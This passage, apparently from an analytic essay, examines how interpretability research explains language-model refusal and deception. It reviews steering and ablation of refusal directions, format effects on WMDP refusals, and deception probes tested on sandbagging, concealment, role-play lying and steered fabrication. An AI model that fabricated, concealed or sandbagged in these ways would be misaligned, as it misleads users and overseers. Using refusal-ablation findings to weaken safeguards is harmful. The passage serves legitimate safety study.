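The directions control the stated reason very well in Gemma and less well in the other two models. The model already refused all of these prompts, and many of them were harmful, which may be why it still often gave safety as its reason when the added direction came from another kind of request.

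Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions share. For each of 11 kinds of request, they ranked 16,384 features in a layer by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on accepted benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Fewer were specific to one or a few kinds of request. In the middle layer, 53 features appeared only in the list for unsupported requests, 43 only in the list for incomplete requests, and 3 only in the list for hate speech.

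The researchers interpret this as a shared core of refusal features plus a tail of features for particular styles and subjects. A shared core would explain why very different directions can all cause refusal. But because few features are active on any one prompt, a list of 1,000 features could include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from benign ones, and these would inflate the overlap. The interventions used only the top ten features for each kind. Adding the average of those ten also increased refusals in Gemma, and random features had much weaker effects.

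How we describe a shared feature can depend on which prompts we use. A language model labelled each feature after reading the prompts that activated the feature most. Given prompts of all kinds, it described one feature as responding to requests with missing input. Given only prompts about crime, it labelled the same feature "malware and doxxing requests", and given only unsupported requests, it described the feature as concerning the translation and transcription of attached media. A researcher who had studied only prompts about crime would have given this feature too narrow a label, as happened with the variable labelled "says Sorry" in the earlier invented model.

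Joad and colleagues say they use these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, "rather than to establish causal mediation". This caution is justified because the model's ordinary refusals may have other causes.

### One variable for whether, several for why

These results suggest that the number of causes depends on how we describe the refusal. Here is an invented model that refuses for two reasons:

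| Internal state | Refuses, citing harm | Refuses, citing inability | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers harm | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Registers inability | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Registers neither | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

If we are explaining whether the model refuses, the first two states have the same effect, a refusal probability of 0.90, so the appropriate cause has two values, some reason to refuse or none. If we are explaining which reason the reply gives, all three states have different effects, and a cause with only those two values would not control which kind of refusal occurred.

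But a variable we define as "some reason to refuse" may not exist as one variable inside the model. Harm and inability might both feed into a common refusal signal, or each might lead to refusal by its own route. Adding directions cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it would cause refusal in both cases. Removing a direction is more informative, because if a single direction decided whether the model refused, removing it should prevent every kind of refusal.

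Joad and colleagues removed a direction that they had derived from safety refusals and tested each model on 47 prompts of each kind. The share that the model still refused was:

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
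| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

The researchers summarise the residual refusal for the four non-safety kinds as roughly 0.3 to 0.5, although some values for Llama and Qwen are lower. The figures for Gemma are the easiest to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma refused. Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of them originally.

This counts against the safety direction as the one cause of refusal, even when we ask only whether the model refuses. It does not quite rule out a common variable, since the safety direction might be an inaccurate estimate of one. Suppose that a common direction $u$ decides whether the model refuses, and that the direction we remove has a cosine of $c$ with it. If the activation varies only along $u$, removal leaves a fraction

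$$1 - c^2$$

of the original signal. With $c = 0.5$, three quarters of the signal remains. Adding a direction is much more forgiving, because a strong enough push along any direction with a positive cosine will move the activation as far along $u$ as we like.

This could explain an asymmetry in Gemma. Adding any of the 11 directions made it refuse nearly everything, but removing any one of them stopped at most 14 per cent of its refusals. Even removing the direction from general harmful requests stopped only 1.8 per cent, so the safety direction in the table above was apparently a different one. Each direction is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, as we would expect if refusal has several routes or if each direction is a poor estimate of a shared one.

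A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds should better estimate anything they share. Joad and colleagues report that removing such a direction suppresses refusal broadly, by 70 to 87 per cent depending on the model. But their detailed results show that those figures come from directions computed from other selections of prompts. For mixtures with equal numbers of each kind, the average reduction was between 27 and 46 per cent. In Gemma, even the most effective direction they report left about 59 per cent of the refusals for the four non-safety kinds. So I think that refusals share a substantial component, but that no single direction found so far explains whether these models refuse across all 11 kinds.

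Other studies also favour a partly shared cause. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using matched prompts and controlled training to isolate refusal from the content of the request. The two kinds share a dominant direction, but what the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. They conclude that both kinds begin with a shared commitment to refuse, which the model then specifies differently for each. Its controls make this study better evidence for a common variable than the cosines in Gemma, though its prompts are a small diagnostic set and not a sample of ordinary use.

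### What counts as refusing

The residual refusals may also include replies that did not depend on a tendency to refuse. If a user asks for a transcript of a missing recording, a model that never refused anything would still have nothing to transcribe. It could invent a transcript, but the correct answer is that there is no recording. Similarly, asking for more information is often the most helpful response to an incomplete request.

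WildGuard tends to count such replies as refusals. In one example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard labelled this a refusal, while the human annotators disagreed with one another. Joad and colleagues had three people label replies to 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 replies where the people agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3 per cent of the time, and phrase matching did so 90.0 per cent of the time. Over the full set, WildGuard's agreement with the majority label fell to 89.5 per cent, mainly because of replies that asked for clarification or gave partial help. Requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities often lead to these replies, so the refusal rates are probably least reliable for the kinds of request that the removal result depends on.

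Finer labels would help explain refusals. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, separates refusals based on inadequate evidence from those based on safety and those with no clear reason. It counts any reply that commits to an answer as an attempted answer, even if the reply also contains refusal language. Phrase matching would label many of these replies as refusals, so the choice of rule could change which interventions seem to affect refusal.

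### Refusal and multiple-choice benchmarks

The format of a question can also determine whether a test measures refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They compared how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B responded to each question in its original form and in an open version without answer options.

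Both models refused some open-ended questions, Llama far more than Qwen. They almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions that Llama usually refused in the open-ended format. Llama chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions it never refused, so its multiple-choice score did not predict whether it would refuse to give the same information in its own words.

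However, the two refusal rates were measured differently. For multiple choice, the researchers counted a refusal when the most probable next token was not A, B, C or D. For open questions, they sampled whole replies, ten per question for Llama and eight for Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases. A model with a 30 per cent chance of starting a refusal would therefore count as never refusing on multiple choice, but could refuse in about three of ten samples on open questions.

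Another experiment measured the probability of "I" as the next token in every prompt format. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but did not demand a particular format, and about 0.05 when it also demanded a bare letter. Since the measure was the same, scoring alone does not explain the difference between formats, which seems to come more from the required form of the answer than from the options. "I" is a good proxy for refusal in open replies, where it began 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals and 1.7 per cent of its other replies. It may be a worse proxy when the model sees options, since a reply could also begin "I think the answer is B".

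The activations also changed with the format. On matched questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the cosine between the activation and a refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for the open version and 0.035 to 0.038 for multiple choice. Benign prompts scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones about 0.34. The drop could mean that the multiple-choice format weakens the refusal signal. But a cosine measures the signal relative to the length of the whole activation, so it would also fall if the format added a lot of other information and left the refusal signal unchanged. The evidence from Qwen is much weaker because its cosines were near zero in both formats and it refused only 67 of the questions in this comparison.

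Epifantsev and colleagues also tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing. They disabled ten attention heads in Llama that strongly promoted the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The researchers conclude that the process for selecting an answer suppresses refusal. The rise in "I" may have a simpler explanation, because probabilities must sum to 1 and weakening the letters leaves more for every other token. The probability of "I" did not rise in Qwen, and even in Llama the letter remained far more likely than "I".

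WMDP measures whether a model can identify hazardous information, not whether it would refuse to provide it. The benchmark compares the correct letter only with the wrong letters, so refusal is not among the options, and choosing a letter is a separate step from knowing the answer. Two models could get the same score even if one would refuse most of these questions from an ordinary user and the other would answer them all.

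## Explaining deception

A company spokesperson who says that an aircraft has no known faults may be lying, misinformed, or an actor reading lines. Her words are the same in each case, and whether she is deceiving anyone depends on what she believes and what she is trying to achieve. Similarly, whether a model's answer is deceptive depends partly on the internal states that produced it, whereas whether it is correct depends partly on the world outside the model. Deception is therefore an unusual thing to explain, because to call an answer deceptive is already to make a claim about its cause.

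### Deceiving, lying and being wrong

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard view in philosophy, on which deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Unlike lying, deception doesn't require an assertion. A footballer can deceive a defender with a feint, and someone can deceive by leaving out a relevant fact.

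This view is hard to apply to language models because philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney avoids the dispute by defining deception only by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think.

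Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a slightly stricter condition. To be capable of deception, a system must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this condition differ in their skill, learning, inclination to deceive, how explicitly they represent what they are doing, and awareness of their situation. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, explains that, for Dung, a system has a goal if crediting it with one helps us to predict its behaviour, even if no internal state directs its actions towards that goal. Thormann therefore classes Dung's definition as behavioural, along with Tarsney's.

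His main objection is that behavioural definitions count honest mistakes as deception. Suppose that a model's training text includes forum posts falsely claiming that there is a seahorse emoji, and that the model comes to represent the claim as true. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts as evidence. This statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, and it also meets Dung's condition if the model aims to please users and convincing them serves that aim. But the model has only passed on its own mistake. Dung agrees that beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have beliefs, so they mostly disagree about which systems have them.

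Thormann replaces belief and desire with simpler states that he defines by their function. Two states count as belief-like and desire-like if together they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the desire-like state represents when what the belief-like state represents is true. It must also be possible to change the behaviour by changing either state alone. A thermostat has both, because its temperature reading and its target can vary independently and together determine whether the heating comes on. On this account, a model strategically deceives you if it causes you to believe a false claim, has a belief-like state that the claim is false, and acts as it does because it has a desire-like state that you believe the claim and a belief-like state that this behaviour will make you believe it.

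### A cause inside the definition

Definitions like Thormann's make an aim to mislead part of deception, so "the model deceived the user because it aimed to mislead her" is partly true by definition. Similarly, we learn little from hearing that the sun caused a sunburn, because "sunburn" means a burn caused by the sun.

An invented example shows which part is true by definition. An aircraft has a fault, and a user asks the model about it and believes whatever the model says.

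| Internal state | Says there is no fault | Deceives the user |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the fault, aims to hide it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Represents the aircraft as sound | 0.90 | 0 |
| Represents the fault, no aim to hide it | 0.05 | 0 |

The top two states are equivalent for explaining the false statement, but for explaining deception the bottom two are equivalent and the top state differs from both. We did not need an experiment to fill in the two zeros, because a model without the aim cannot count as deceiving anyone.

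This is an exception to the earlier result that a coarser description of the outputs can merge causes but never split them. The top two states assign the same probability as each other to every output, so no description of the outputs could separate them. "Deceives" does separate them, because whether a sentence counts as deceptive depends on the state that produced it, which means the description does not group outputs.

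The difference between 0.90 and 0.05 in the middle column, however, is not a matter of definition. Whether an aim to hide the fault makes a false statement more likely is a causal question, like whether the sun caused a particular red patch of skin. To ask it, a researcher has to describe the effect without mentioning the aim, such as by describing what the model says or what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a metric for deception in dialogue called belief misalignment. A researcher would also want to know what gave the model the aim, and whether the same internal state causes other deceptive replies.

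All this assumes that an aim can be found inside a model. To test this, Thormann proposes training a probe to detect when a model represents another agent as acquiring a false belief, and checking whether that representation is active at the end of a deceptive answer. He then proposes disturbing the activations that the probe relies on most, to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. He cites some encouraging results. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish what a character in a story believes from what is true in the story. Yang and colleagues (2024) got honest answers from models instructed to lie by replacing some of their late activations with those from honest runs. But Thormann does not think anyone has yet shown that models choose their words because of the predicted effect on a listener.

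The search could also fail, for reasons unrelated to honesty, if an intention belongs to the model as a whole and to no particular part. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, accept that an intention might correspond to a single variable in a model's computation, but they also consider this possibility. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare it to a chess program that often wins with discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through moves, without any internal variable for discovered attacks. If deception in a language model worked like that, the description "it aimed to mislead her" might predict the model's behaviour well, but there would be no single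 variable to patch or remove.

### One probe for strategic deception

Many researchers have nevertheless looked for a direction that reveals deceptive intent. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The probe's training examples come in pairs that share a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, but have different system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It receives no activations from the last five tokens of the statement, so that it cannot succeed by detecting whether the statement turns out to be true.

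The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, or area under the curve. If we pick one deceptive reply and one honest reply at random, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives the deceptive one the higher score $s$:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{deceptive}} > s_{\text{honest}})$$

A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

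Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored above 0.96 on scenarios very different from its training data. In one, a model plays a trading bot that can trade on an illicit tip and then conceal this from its boss. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The results suggested that pretending to be deceptive and deceiving for a reason have something in common inside the model. But the probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies, and in later tests, probes of this kind often flagged fiction as deceptive.

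### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They took 16 types from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, exaggeration, evasion, concealment, forgery and overt lies. For each type, they had a language model write an honest and a deceptive system prompt. For concealment, the honest prompt told the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the deceptive one told it to hide how it knew things. They trained a probe on each pair, using Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own replies, five of them from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

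| Probe | Mean AUC over ten test sets |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the general prompts from 2025 | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best matched probe for each set | 0.797 |

The gain from matching varied widely between datasets. On a dataset in which the model tries to convince a user of something, the baseline scored 0.984 and the best matched probe scored 0.985. On a MASK dataset about well-known facts, the baseline scored 0.374 and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

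A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the baseline did detect something on that set but ranked the replies the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would have given 0.626. In one example, the system prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The baseline flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly treated it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie.

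The mean of 0.797 overstates how well matching works, because the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. Some of the winners will have been lucky. If 16 probes all had a true AUC of 0.70 and each measurement had an independent sampling error of 0.04, the best would score about 0.77 on average. The errors of real probes are correlated, so luck probably contributed less, but anyone who had to choose a probe in advance should still expect a mean below 0.797.

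Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so the rankings are not just noise. They also generated a new test set for each of the 16 types, so that they knew the right match beforehand. The matched probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where chance would give about 3, and it beat the baseline for 12. Matching therefore helps, but for half of the types at least three other probes did better than the matched one.

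Some of the 16 probes may measure much the same thing. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers sorted the 16 probes into four clusters, one of which contained only the probe for citing counterfeit sources. They think the 16 prompts may find fewer than 16 distinct directions for deceptive intent.

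It is less certain that these directions represent intent. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But both examples in each training pair contain the same statement, so a probe can learn only from the difference in prompts. It could just as easily learn to detect an instruction to play an unusual role as an intention to deceive.

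### What the test sets count as deception

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to find out what eight earlier probes respond to. They asked models factual questions under 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the false answers with true ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. A version of the 2025 probe scored 0.862 on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. On these examples, however, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. When the researchers placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt, the score fell to 0.438. Another probe, which reads the activations after asking the model "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

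The researchers suspected that the probes were tracking disobedience. In a further test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is true but has the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. Seven of the eight probes tended to rate the true answer as the dishonest one, and the eighth had its scores reversed on other tests too. The version of the 2025 probe scored 0.170. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the model's instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the persona answers even under the same prompt, so activations contain information about whether a statement contradicts what the assistant would normally say.

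Von Klinski and colleagues also define a lie this way. On their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat, because the ordinary assistant would deny it. They defend the definition by arguing that a false claim can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it. The definition is reasonable if the concern is harm to users, but it makes lying a different thing to explain from deception in Thormann's sense, because a model can lie without aiming to make anyone believe what it says.

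Smith and colleagues argue that the labels in most test sets are doubtful for similar reasons. They separate reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception that depends on what the other party believes, such as a poker player's bluff. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

Role-play is another problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach and whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which it snapped to attention and looked the President in the eye. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked the same model who had probably written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

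A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained this so persistently that they think its belief about its own identity had changed. If so, its false answers were not lies. In a different test, a user claimed to be building a bioweapon and demanded a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Because the model disclosed this, it was probably not trying to deceive the user.

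Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of these doubts, since the reasoning sometimes includes an explicit plan to mislead someone. But a probe trained on such examples might detect only language about deception, and miss cases where a model deceives without writing about it.

These problems affect explanation as well as detection. If a test set mixes reflexes, fiction and real attempts to mislead, the average difference between its "deceptive" and "honest" activations will blend all three, like the circuit that came from a mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. A probe may also work on one set and fail on another because the sets label different things as deception, rather than because the model has several ways of deceiving.

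### Deceiving with and without instructions

Most training data for probes comes from models that were following an instruction to deceive, but the main worry is about models that deceive without one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous setting, it included an incentive to deceive instead of an instruction, and another language model judged whether each reply was honest.

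Luikham computed a direction for each type of deception in the instructed and spontaneous settings by subtracting average activations. In layer 35, over the tokens of the reply, the directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. At the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008. The similarity in this layer therefore seems to appear mainly once the model is writing the deceptive text.

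Probes that only had to separate honest from deceptive replies transferred well. Training on spontaneous deception and testing on instructed deception gave an accuracy of 98 per cent, and the best result in the other direction was 89 per cent. Probes that also had to name the type of deception did much worse when they went from instructed to spontaneous replies:

| Spontaneous replies | Probe trained on spontaneous replies | Probe trained on instructed replies |
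|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 92.5% correct | 16.4% correct |
| Omission | 77.1% correct | 39.3% correct |
| Honest | 94.5% correct | 99.5% correct |

When the model fabricates or omits information unprompted, something that distinguishes the two under instruction is evidently missing or different. Transfer from unprompted to instructed cases was good, with at least 92 per cent correct in every class.

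None of these figures can identify a proportionate cause, because a probe shows only which states accompany deception. Steering sets the state, so it can provide the right kind of evidence. Luikham added each direction to the activations at every token while the model wrote, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission:

| Prompt and type of deception | No steering | With instructed direction | With spontaneous direction |
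|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The scores compare a reply with the stated fact, whatever the model's aim, so these effects are not true by definition. They also give a rough test of whether to merge the two directions into one cause. The directions have similar effects on omission, particularly when the model is instructed to be honest. But the instructed direction has a far larger effect on fabrication, so a single variable covering both directions would not have a definite effect. However, Luikham compared the directions at the same strength, and a stronger push along the spontaneous direction might have narrowed the gap, if the text remained coherent.

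Subtracting the directions reduced deception. Among the few replies that contained spontaneous fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made about 97 per cent honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86 per cent honest. Subtracting random directions made 35 per cent honest, so some of these replies were easy to change.

The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that position was right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting invented things and declining to answer questions about them.

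Steering along a direction can strongly affect deception even when the direction is nearly useless for predicting it, possibly because runs ordinarily differ little along that direction. Suppose that, just before the reply, deceptive and honest runs differ along some direction by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The two groups would overlap so much that the best cut-off would classify only 54 per cent of runs correctly. A researcher could still find the direction by averaging over many runs, and then push the activation much further along it than it ordinarily goes. Steering would then show that the direction can produce deception, but the small natural differences along it might explain little of why the model deceives in one run and not in another.

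### One cause with variants, or several causes

One interpretation of these results is that models have a shared variable for departing from what they represent as true, and that fabrication, omission and other forms of deception are variants of it. The cosines of about 0.5 support this, as do the probes that transfer between settings and the steering directions that work in both. Natarajan and colleagues also found that some of their generated test sets, such as those for evasion and forgery, were easy for many probes, which they take as a sign of a shared signal.

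The alternative is that the word "deception" covers behaviours with different causes. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds to have separate mechanisms. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that standard detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Luikham's type-level probes and the isolated probe for counterfeit sources also support this view. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probe that has learned to detect obedience or role-play can fail to transfer even if the model has only one mechanism for deceiving.

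Both interpretations could be right about different effects, as they were for refusals, where the directions shared something but led to different stated reasons. Fabricating and omitting may belong to one class of causes if we want to explain whether a reply departs from the facts the model has, but they need separate classes if we want to explain how the reply misleads. The word "deception" could also be too broad for either question. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one protects the home addresses of public figures, and one sends a user with chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. Someone searching for the cause of "withholding information" might treat them as a single mechanism, although a developer would want to remove only the first.

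Current evidence supports a shared variable for producing misleading text better than it supports one for aiming to mislead. In Luikham's experiment, the overlap in layer 35 was almost absent before the reply began, and a direction that makes a model omit facts may have nothing to do with what the user will believe. A better test of the aim would vary what the user believes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, the whining is probably a habit. A model that aims to mislead should change its story when the user already knows the truth or has seen through the lie. If removing a candidate variable stopped these changes but left the model able to state the facts and to write fiction on request, there would be much stronger evidence that the variable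 is the aim.

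## Whether the right grouping of behaviour is chosen or discovered

Fabricating a fact and omitting one count as the same behaviour if we ask whether a reply departs from the facts, but as two behaviours if we ask how it misleads. The grouping therefore seems to be at least partly a choice made by the person asking. Researchers also sometimes abandon a grouping because of what they find inside a model, which suggests that they can discover a better one. Which grouping is right could depend on the question someone asks, the mechanisms behind the behaviour, the distinctions that a cause can control, or the practical use of the explanation.

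### The question someone asks

In a story from Alan Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* (1981), a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other businesses. Bas van Fraassen (1980) made such alternatives part of the why-question. Gijsbers reports in *Explanation and determination* (2011) that philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve contrasts.

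On this view, the right way to group a model's behaviour depends on which alternative we are asking about. "Why did the model refuse?" might mean "Why did it refuse instead of complying?" or "Why did it refuse instead of asking what I meant?" These questions can have different answers. In the earlier example, the word that best explained GPT-2's choice of "barking" changed with the alternative that "barking" was compared with.

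The asker's assumptions also help to exclude irrelevant causes. When a plant dies because nobody watered it, we don't normally cite the Queen of England's failure to water it, even though the plant would have survived if she had. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* surveys the debate this example comes from. Philosophers usually exclude such causes by appeal to pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean and what they find worth saying. Weslake's *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation* (2013) argues that some cases about omissions need a subtler pragmatic solution. A few philosophers treat proportionality itself as pragmatic. They think "the target was scarlet" can be a true explanation of the pigeon's peck, but an odd thing to say when "red" would do.

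This view may seem to allow too much. Someone could ask why a reply began with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the view gives no reason to consider that a worse question than why the model refused. I think we should accept this, because choosing a question neither determines its answer nor guarantees that it has a good one. When Tan and colleagues looked for a single token that would have rescued a failed reply, they often found none. In those cases, the question "Why this token and not the right one?" rested on a false assumption about the model. We can choose what to ask, but we have to discover whether the question makes sense for the model and whether its answer extends to other prompts.

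### The mechanisms behind the behaviour

If one disease name turned out to cover two unrelated infections, doctors would have a good reason to replace it with two names. Some philosophers recommend this policy for scientific categories in general. As Carl Craver (2009) summarises it, we should split a category if different mechanisms explain its members, and merge two categories if the same mechanism explains both.

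*Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* applies the policy to a category that seems to lack a shared mechanism. Scientists could revise or replace the category, and the paper favours replacing it with narrower terms such as "S-addiction" and "T-addiction". Researchers could treat refusal the same way. If refusals of harmful requests and of impossible ones had separate causes, "refusal" might be a poor category to explain, however natural the word seems. Rai and colleagues' method of grouping prompts by the connections they depend on is a step in this direction.

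Craver objects that the policy still leaves us with choices. The members of a category usually take part in many mechanisms, and whether we merge or split them can vary "depending on which mechanism one consults" (quoted in *In Response to Craver*, 2016). We also have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same type and where each one ends. In GPT-2 Small, the same attention head copies the right name whichever order the names come in, but the signals that direct it differ with the order. We would count one mechanism if we included only the head, and two if we also included the signals.

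Using mechanisms to find the right grouping may also be circular. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, points out that the standard definitions all describe a mechanism as organised parts whose interactions bring about or constitute some phenomenon. We therefore need to know the phenomenon before we can say which parts belong to the mechanism. Anyone searching for "the mechanism of refusal" has already grouped some replies as refusals.

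Even a complete record of how a system works may not determine how we should divide it into parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. We can describe the circuit using two intermediate variables, one for whether the first two inputs match and one for whether the last two match. The output is 1 if these variables are equal. We could also keep the first variable and replace the second with the final answer, which the output then copies. We can translate each description into the other without losing information.

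Yet the two descriptions give different causes. Suppose both pairs match, so the output is 1. In the original description, changing the variable for the first pair while holding the other variable fixed changes the output to 0. In the alternative description, the same procedure leaves the output at 1, because the variable we hold fixed is the answer itself. The results don't conflict, because holding different things fixed makes these different interventions. But whether the match between the first two inputs counts as a cause of the output depends on which interventions we treat as basic.

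Interpretability researchers face this problem with sparse autoencoders, because larger ones often split one feature into several. Williams and colleagues argue that this splitting is a defect only if a network has one true set of parts, which they doubt. They would judge a way of dividing the network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and intervene on it, which can vary with the researcher's purpose.

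Mechanisms can also differ in ways that don't matter to the behaviour. Suppose the pigeon's brain processes dark reds and light reds very differently, although she pecks at both. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes Michael Strevens's view, on which this difference might justify an explanation that mentions dark red. Brian Weatherson objects that explanations in psychology and economics are often good even though the underlying physical processes vary widely. He thinks the choice of explanation should depend on whether the cases belong together from the point of view of the science in question.

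Finally, two mechanisms may occur together in all the initial cases. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* considers this problem for consciousness. If two brain processes accompanied all the reports of experience that scientists first studied, and one later occurred without the other, the early cases could not show which process made those people conscious. Similarly, a model might represent its claims as false and aim to mislead in every deceptive reply that a researcher first collects. If it later plays a flat-earther and represents its claim as false without aiming to mislead anyone, the mechanisms alone won't settle whether that reply is deceptive.

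The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a first description can be provisional. According to Williams and colleagues, the search for a mechanism typically begins with a description of a phenomenon, and further observations of behaviour then guide the search. Research on refusal has roughly followed this pattern. Researchers began with harmful requests and found a direction that seemed to control refusal. They then found that removing a safety direction often did not stop other kinds of refusal. This result is a reason to doubt that "refusal" names one thing, but it does not establish what the new categories should be. Researchers can therefore use findings about mechanisms to correct a grouping, but they need an initial grouping to begin the search.

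### What a cause can control

A cause cannot explain a distinction it never affects. If a direction always changes the probabilities of "I can't" and "I'm unable" by the same factor, it may help explain why the model refused, but not why it produced one phrase rather than the other. The rule for merging effects groups such outcomes together. The grouping therefore seems to be discovered, since we find it by intervening on the cause and observing which outcomes' probabilities always change by the same factor.

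Kinney and Watson's objection was that the rule can merge outcomes as different as dying before 50 and dying after 90. A defender could reply that the merger only concerns smoking, and that some other cause would keep the two apart. Here is an invented model in which that happens:

| Intervention | Refuses, citing harm | Refuses, citing inability | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
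| Add direction A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Add direction B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

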